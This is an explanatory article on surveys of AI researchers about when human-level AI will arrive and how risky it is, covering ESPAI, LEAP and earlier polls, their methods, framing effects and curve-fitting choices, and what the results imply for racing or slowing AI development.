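# Surveys of AI researchers on timelines and risks, and what they imply for racing, slowing down or cooperating

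## What are these surveys, and what could they tell someone deciding whether to race?

Since the early 2010s, academics and research groups have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything people can, and how likely this is to end in catastrophe. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, with academic collaborators. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

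People draw opposite conclusions from numbers like these. Some argue that human-level AI is close and that whoever has it first gains an enormous advantage, so we must be first. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival company or country. President Donald Trump resists a slowdown out of a similar worry that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

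The opposing argument is that we must slow down because the people who build these systems see a real chance of disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. By September 2026, researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction had reached millions of people who had not heard them before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction as bewilderment that anybody is racing at all.

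Someone can believe both figures and still not know whether to race, partly because of how the figures are produced and partly because of the questions these researchers have seldom been asked.

### From an answer to a date

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, ran one of the earlier surveys, in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, since some people worried about superintelligent machines and others thought the idea was science fiction. They reported the year with a "one in two chance" and the year with a nine in ten chance, and later surveys have used the same form. A 50% date is the year by which the respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The same person's 10% date, which may matter more to someone planning for a surprise, can fall much earlier.

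In ESPAI the question about dates comes in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half get the fixed-years framing, in which they see three dates and give a probability for each. For most milestones the dates are 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For human-level machines the last date is 40 years ahead instead of 50, because of a mistake in an earlier round that the organisers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

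Either way, each person supplies three points, and three points do not make a forecast for every year. The organisers therefore fit a smooth curve through them, from the gamma family, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Call the curve of respondent *i* F*ᵢ*(*t*), the probability that the milestone has arrived by year *t*. The group's forecast is the plain average of the curves:

F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*

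The published 50% date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. Suppose three respondents' curves stand at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although only one of the three would have named that year. The calculation includes people who answer "never" by giving them a date 100 million years away. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The 2047 date therefore depends partly on the method.

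For questions about outcomes, respondents assume that human-level machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad, so no curve is needed. The organisers can then report the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, or the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people give the extremely bad result 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. If the most worried of them moves from 50% to 90%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 21.2%. Both are pooling rules, or ways of turning many people's probabilities into one, and a newspaper can make the same answers look calmer or more alarming by choosing which one to report.

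Some surveys let respondents answer in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included an open question. The subtitle answers the title's question by saying that the survey "suggests not". This need not contradict the 5%, because a researcher who writes 5% in a box marked "extremely bad" may not mention extinction unprompted.

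### Three names for human-level AI

Most ESPAI dates refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should leave aside tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while many people still worked in jobs that machines could do but had not yet been installed to do.

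Respondents must also assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the HLMI date is a forecast for a world without, say, a devastating war. It is unclear from the wording whether a negotiated halt to AI development would count as a disruption. A government would be wrong to read 2047 as a date that will hold whatever it decides.

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents place it many decades later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same, since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks.

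Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. OpenAI uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Because "most" is a lower bar than HLMI's "every", a system could be AGI by OpenAI's standard and still fall well short of HLMI. A follow-up survey in 2019 kept the term HLMI but changed its definition, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so that survey's dates are not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

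### Who answers ESPAI, and which questions they see

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2022 round had gone to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML only, and received 738 responses (17%). The number of responses grew almost fourfold because the mailing list was longer, even though the response rate fell slightly. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were still to come when it wrote its *FAQ* on the method.

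The only requirement for taking part is a recent publication, which shows that a person can do machine learning research but gives no evidence of skill in forecasting.

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the results could be distorted by non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. To reduce this risk, the organisers offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, after finding in a small trial that payment substantially raised the response rate. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have no special reason to open it.

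Each respondent sees only some of the questions, which software assigns at random to keep the survey short. This is why 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI, but only 774 on FAOL and around 250 on each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Some critics took the small counts to mean that most respondents had skipped the awkward questions. AI Impacts replies that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

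Random assignment also lets researchers measure framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. The people who get the fixed-years version differ only by chance from those who get the fixed-probabilities version, so if the two groups give very different dates for HLMI, the wording is responsible. Few surveys of expert opinion include a check like this, and the results have made it hard to justify quoting a single date.

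### What a decision to race depends on

Anyone who chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is already guessing at its benefits and harms. AI Impacts offers this as a reason for collecting researchers' guesses: without a trustworthy model, the rough estimates of many informed people are often better than the unspoken ones of whoever happens to be in charge. It also warns against acting on the exact numbers. The guesses that bear on racing concern at least five things:

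1. when the technology arrives;
2. how dangerous it is;
3. how far the danger depends on the speed of development;
4. what rivals will do;
5. how bad it would be if a rival won.

ESPAI is mostly about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Timing is closer to the respondents' expertise, though Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of "non-technical factors". Money, regulation and war could all change the date. The danger depends on how hard it will be to control a very capable system, which is partly a technical question, and on what governments and criminals would do with one, which is not.

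The headline risk figure helps least with the question of how speed affects danger. Respondents estimate the probability of disaster without being told who built the machines or how hurriedly, so their answers average over futures in which developers race and futures in which they take their time. Suppose a respondent thinks the race is 90% likely to continue and puts the risk of disaster at 5%. That could mean a risk of 5.5% with racing and 0.5% without it, since 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. It could equally mean 5% either way. The answer therefore doesn't show whether slowing down would remove almost all of the danger, as in the first case, or none of it, as in the second.

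The most relevant ESPAI question asks which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. It tells them to assume that any change of speed affects all projects equally, so a slower rate would mean a joint slowdown, in which all leading developers or countries slow together. A researcher could consistently welcome that and oppose a unilateral slowdown, in which one slows while its rivals do not. A more recent survey, covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, asked researchers about policy directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios reported. His job gives him a good view of the technical side, but this is one person's opinion.

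What rivals will do is a question about strategy. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats the choice of whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors as a game, because another party is making the same choice. The best move can depend on what each side expects of the other, and a publication at NeurIPS is no evidence of insight into the plans of the Chinese government or a competitor's leaders. The early signs for cooperation are not encouraging. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that getting companies and countries to slow could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. China has called the American labs' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Surveys can reach other kinds of expert. For *Safety Takes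 a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, the Institute for Security and Technology gave experts extra questions in their own fields, and 42 completed the cybersecurity section.

How bad it would be if a rival won depends first on who is asking. The rival may be another company in the same city or another government, and the loss may be a market or a military balance. ESPAI addresses this only indirectly, by asking how much concern people should have about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question doesn't specify which rulers or compare their winning with anyone else's, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers cannot separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. The rest depends on political judgement and values, on which a machine learning researcher's opinion deserves about as much weight as any other well-informed citizen's.

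## When do researchers expect human-level AI?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the latest round with published results, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. In spring 2026, another panel of experts gave a median date of 2050, but for a different kind of machine and under two conditions. These similar dates do not show a consensus, because the surveys asked about different events and individual experts disagreed by decades.

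### Early polls, and a lower bar

In the early 1970s, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and the largest group thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away, according to Müller and Bostrom. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

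Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" in their 2012–13 survey because they wanted a definition that would not put off sceptics. They chose "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The later Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) kept the name but made the definition stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

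Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses (31%). The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

The overall median of 2040 depends largely on who replied. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. People who go to a conference on general intelligence presumably think it is worth working on, and 65% of them answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The most cited authors' median of 2050 is a better measure of what leading technical researchers thought in 2013, though only 29 of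 them replied.

### Thirteen years in one

The first ESPAI round, in 2016, had 352 respondents, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. This was 21 years later than the equivalent date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But ESPAI asked about a much more capable machine and averaged respondents' probability curves instead of taking the middle date, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had lost confidence. The 2022 round used very similar questions and produced almost the same date, 2060.

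Then in 2023 the date fell to 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before. The 10% date moved less, from 2029 to 2027. (The 50% date for FAOL also fell, but only to 2116.)

This jump very probably reflects a real change of opinion, not just a change in who was surveyed. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original pair. They also ran a significance test on the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

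The cause of the shift is less clear. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT and two well-publicised open letters on AI safety came out, and the first serious moves towards regulation began. Forecasts for particular tasks moved less than one might expect if respondents had been reacting to particular new abilities. Of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within a decade or so, which left less room for forecasts to move. Even so, it looks as if many researchers changed their general outlook more than their view of any one task.

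Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance that remained when they joined, this method projects another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 from the direct question. The method assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said the first, so the projection may be too long. On the other hand, reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

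### What a 10% date is good for

In ESPAI's forecast, HLMI has a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2027. If it doesn't exist by then, that will be consistent with the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. An early date with a low probability is useful to people who need a long time to prepare or who would suffer badly if unprepared.

Suppose that preparing costs *C*, that being caught unprepared costs *L*, and that preparation prevents the whole of this loss. If F(*t*) is the probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*, being ready by then is worth the money when

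F(*t*) × *L* > *C*

Preparing for human-level AI by the 10% date is worthwhile if the loss from being unprepared would be more than ten times the cost of preparing. By the 50% date, 2047, the loss only has to be more than twice the cost. A government that thinks the loss would be a hundred times the cost therefore has no reason to wait until 2047.

The published 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is an average of the respondents' curves, so it doesn't show how much they agreed. The average would be 10% if every respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by then, but also if a tenth of them were certain it would arrive by then and the rest were certain it wouldn't. In the second case, a planner should find the tenth who expect HLMI and ask what they know. Müller and Bostrom's 10% date is instead the median of the individual dates, so half of their respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2022.

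The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most respondents therefore expected some time to adjust, but not confidently enough for planners to rely on it.

### LEAP's AGI question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry every month, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

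AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, measured against how people performed in 2025. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the results has a looser version, in which the system beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

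This is easier than HLMI in some ways, since the system needs no robot body, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a human worker. But it is harder in another way, because the system has to be for sale and HLMI only has to be feasible.

LEAP's panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

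It would be a mistake to report this as "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The 50% applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, and the median expert gives those futures 80%. To remove the condition, multiply:

P(by year *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by year *t*, given before 2100)

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | With the condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
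| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Based on these numbers, the chance of human-level AI reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

The other condition, that panelists agree, is more of a problem. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will argue about it for another five years, should answer 2045. One who is 90% sure that AGI will exist, and 90% sure that most panelists would then recognise it, should answer 81%, which is nearly the published figure. An impressive product could also persuade a majority too early. Nobody knows who would be voting in 2070, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey.

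*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Institute misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question. Panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, but the Institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", the figure would be 25%, even if they all thought rapid progress very unlikely. The Institute revised its wording after the criticism. The question about AGI does ask for a probability, so it avoids this error, but the answers are still forecasts of other people's opinions.

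### Views of AI's impact since 2025

The eighth wave also repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts now give AI a 35% chance of being a level 8 technology, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10.

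The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their forecasts on average, which a change in who took part cannot explain. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the likeliest level rose from 38% to 53%. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

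Newer survey waves have not replaced the AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which was about harms, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which was about benefits. Neither wave's published highlights include a new AGI date.

ESPAI has been slower to publish its results. In July 2025 Katja Grace, its lead author, replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In January 2026 the AI Impacts blog still listed no post with them. People therefore still use answers from October 2023, including in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April.

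### Whether current methods will get there

A March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, considered how human-level AI might be built. Francesca Rossi, then the AAAI's president, chaired a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who also drew on feedback from the wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The report's survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of all respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI.

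A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect AGI by 2030, if they expect a new method to arrive in 2028. The panel doubted scaling because current systems were poor at long-term planning, could not learn continuously and could not remember past events as people do, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

Since then the methods have kept improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews four sources of progress: pretraining on very large datasets, reinforcement learning, giving a model more computing time to answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. In March 2025, Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. By Todd's scoring, AI experts expected slower progress than there was.

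That counts against reading the 76% as a sign that progress was about to stall. It doesn't settle whether scaling is enough for AGI, partly because "current approaches" is so vague that both sides would say they were right if a company got AGI by adding continuous learning to today's models.

Researchers have misjudged methods before. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models. Nearly 18% said no method would ever contribute.

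### The trend and the spread

| Survey | Asked in | What has to exist | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | the same | 2060 | about 37 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | the same | 2047 | 24 |
| LEAP, experts | 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, and a majority of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

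Only the three ESPAI dates are properly comparable. They barely changed for six years, then became much earlier in the last survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in a 2019 survey, people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date later, from 2062 to 2076, although the definition had changed in between. The evidence for a trend towards earlier dates therefore comes mostly from the change between 2022 and 2023, with some support from LEAP's impact question.

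LEAP's date is also surprisingly late. Its definition of AGI doesn't require robots, and its experts made their forecasts after two and a half more years of rapid progress, so one would expect a date well before ESPAI's 2047. The need for agreement may explain some of this, and LEAP's experts may also be more cautious than researchers who publish conference papers. We can't tell without asking both groups the same question.

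The differences between individuals are larger than any of these shifts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the standard deviation of the 50% dates, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 153 years. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very distant answers caused much of this spread. They also raised the mean to 2081, while the median was 2040. Seven other respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and the averages exclude them.

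The bands around the forecasts in ESPAI's charts show how precisely the survey measures the average opinion. The band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign that researchers have since converged.

LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. Two experts can each be that unsure around quite different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example of wide disagreement. In 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30% or lower.

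For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually at developing AI itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and how soon. The remaining steps could take a few years if AI greatly speeds up AI research, or decades if it runs into some other bottleneck.

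Croxton reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that by November 2026 some experts were saying superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Such AI would be more capable than HLMI, but even in 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

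## How far does the wording of the question change the timelines?

The combined forecast in the 2023 round of ESPAI gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task (HLMI) by 2047, and of machines that can do every job (FAOL) by 2116. Software randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so the 69-year gap comes from the questions rather than from who answered them. A subtler change, asking for a probability instead of a year, moves the HLMI date by 17 years. Analysts make further choices when they turn the answers into a curve.

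### Every task and every job

Both questions use the same standard, that unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people, and both are about feasibility rather than adoption. The HLMI question applies this standard to every task, while the FAOL question applies it first to a single occupation and then to all occupations.

A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate and making the incision. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of these, and the same goes for every other job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, as Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, points out. It could even arrive earlier, if some tasks belong to no occupation. For anyone with consistent views, the probabilities for every year *t* should satisfy

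F_FAOL(*t*) ≥ F_HLMI(*t*)

The combined forecasts have broken this rule in every round, according to Grace and colleagues:

| Round | HLMI, 10% date | FAOL, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But because both groups were random samples of the same researchers, a typical researcher would presumably have given either date, depending on which question they were asked.

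In 2023, the 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were only ten years apart, mostly because of averaging. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away. The average FAOL curve reaches 10% after only 14 years because a minority of respondents think full automation is likely to come soon.

### What could explain 69 years

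Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. The survey's other results allow a rough test of each.

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Perhaps people who answered the FAOL question allowed for wars or economic collapse. Suppose that this is the only difference between the questions, and call *d*(*t*) the chance that a disruption has held up machines that would otherwise have arrived by year *t*. Then

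F_FAOL(*t*) = F_HLMI(*t*) × [1 − *d*(*t*)]

When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI had passed 50%. For disruption to explain this gap, *d*(2051) would have to be more than 60%. Researchers would have to think it more likely than not that some disaster would hold back AI within 28 years, which is hard to believe of people who were publishing AI research. The clause may explain a little of the gap, but surely not most of it.

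Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing their questions, that some respondents imagined machines taking over the jobs. But the questions about individual occupations use the same definition, and their answers were not especially late. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), researchers expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. If respondents had been adding many decades for adoption, they should have added them here too. They might have expected adoption to be slow only in the last few jobs, but this would need a separate explanation.

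People may also picture physical work when they think about jobs and desk work when they think about tasks. Since robots have lagged behind software, that would make their FAOL forecasts later. However, when respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by life, physical and social sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Apart from healthcare, physical work is not the obvious obstacle to automating these jobs.

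The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they think will be especially hard to automate and give a date for it. Finally, they say when *all* occupations will be automatable, and they can't consistently choose a date before the one they just gave. People who get the HLMI question see no examples beforehand.

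This matters because all jobs are automatable only once the slowest one is. Suppose ten difficult jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten will be is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who thinks about one typical difficult job will say 90%. The jobs would actually depend on some of the same advances, so the right answer would be between 35% and 90%. The same reasoning applies to "every task", but it is easier to overlook when nobody has asked you to think of a hard one.

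Answers to one of the narrower questions support this explanation. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, although it is supposed to cover every task, presumably including that one. The mathematics question did not follow a list of occupations, so a single hard example seems to have been enough to produce a later date than the general question did.

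Thinking about the hardest cases is a sensible way to answer a question about all cases, which counts in favour of the FAOL answers. But a respondent who has just tried to think of the last job to be automated may give too much weight to whatever came to mind, so 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast. The organisers could learn more by asking some people about FAOL without the preceding questions, and others about HLMI after they had named a very hard task.

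### Asking for a year or for a probability

The fixed-probabilities group gives years and the fixed-years group gives probabilities, but both describe points on the same kind of curve. If you think HLMI has a 50% chance of existing by 2043, then your 50% date is 2043, and it shouldn't matter which you were asked for.

People asked for probabilities give later forecasts than people asked for years. Grace reports that in 2016, respondents asked for a 50% date gave a median of 40 years, but those asked about the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. In a regression in the 2016 paper, asking for years shortened the time to a respondent's 50% date by about 29%. This estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.044), and *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a larger effect of 57% in its 2019 survey.

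In 2023, the combined 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) in the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 (34 years away) in the fixed-years group. The organisers get the published date of 2047 by giving both groups equal weight.

Adamczewski found the same effect in a more ordinary forecast, of when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave this a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

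AI researchers aren't unusual in this respect. Grace saw the same effect in most of the questions her team tested on paid online workers, and psychologists who study forecasting had described it before. Their research gives no clear guidance on which version produces more accurate forecasts, according to the 2016 survey paper, so weighting the versions equally avoids having to choose one.

The two wordings and the two ways of asking make four versions of the question. Adamczewski gives the median answers to each in 2023, before any curve fitting:

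| | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The chance a typical researcher gave for 2043, then 20 years away, could be 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the version of the question. The relative difference was even larger in 2016, when the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a factor of 1,000.

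The wording also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years that matched fixed probabilities, and this version of the question produces earlier dates. Their 2040 is therefore best compared with ESPAI's answers to the same version. By Grace's count, the median of those answers in 2016 was 2057, somewhat closer to 2040 than the published 2061. By 2023 the combined date for this version was also 2040, though ESPAI's definition of the machine was far more demanding.

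### Adamczewski's reanalysis

After the 2023 results came out, Adamczewski reanalysed the individual answers, varying the steps of the analysis to see which ones affected the results. Each respondent had entered three numbers, and none saw the gamma curves that the organisers later fitted to their answers.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, shape and scale, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. The mismatch is often small. For someone who gives the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 years and 90% after 53 years.

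For other respondents the fit is terrible. One of Adamczewski's examples is a person who thought that a milestone had a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years. He compares the gamma curve with a "flexible" curve, which has enough freedom to pass through all three points:

| What the respondent answered | Gamma curve | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at the earliest date | 10% | 10% |
| 50%, at the middle date | 50% | 50% |
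| 90%, after 150 years | 99.98% | 90% |

This person thought there was a one in ten chance that the milestone would take more than 150 years. The gamma curve reduces that to about one in 5,000.

The trouble comes partly from how the organisers chose the best curve. They minimised the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities *pᵢ* and the curve's probabilities *qᵢ*:

Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

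By this measure, turning 90% into 99.98% is about as bad as turning 50% into 60%, since both are off by ten percentage points. But the first error removes nearly all of someone's doubt, and the second only nudges an opinion. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not:

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *qᵢ*)]

Relative to a perfect fit, the log loss penalizes a change from 90% to 99.98% about 26 times as much as a change from 50% to 60%. He estimates that the original method fit more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly.

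One might expect the headline date to move a lot once these are repaired, but it barely moves. Neither the log loss nor the flexible curves make much difference to the combined forecast, and nor do several other standard families of curve. Adamczewski admits that he doesn't fully understand why, although most of the original fits were acceptable. (His flexible curves come from his own commercial software and the full method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.)

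The method of combining the curves matters more. The organisers average everyone's probabilities. Averaging their years would be useless, because 100 million years stands for "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Adamczewski uses the median, which gives the same curve whether it is taken over the years or the probabilities.

Changing from the mean to the median makes the combined curve steeper. It starts lower, so the early dates move later, and it ends higher, so the late dates move earlier. The 50% date, in the middle, can stay nearly the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalysed the 2016 answers with a related method, using the median shape and scale, and got 2058 instead of 2061. The choice makes a bigger difference for FAOL, where opinion is badly split. Adamczewski finds one large group of respondents giving probabilities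 near 0% for dates around 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near 100%, so neither a mean nor a median describes both groups well.

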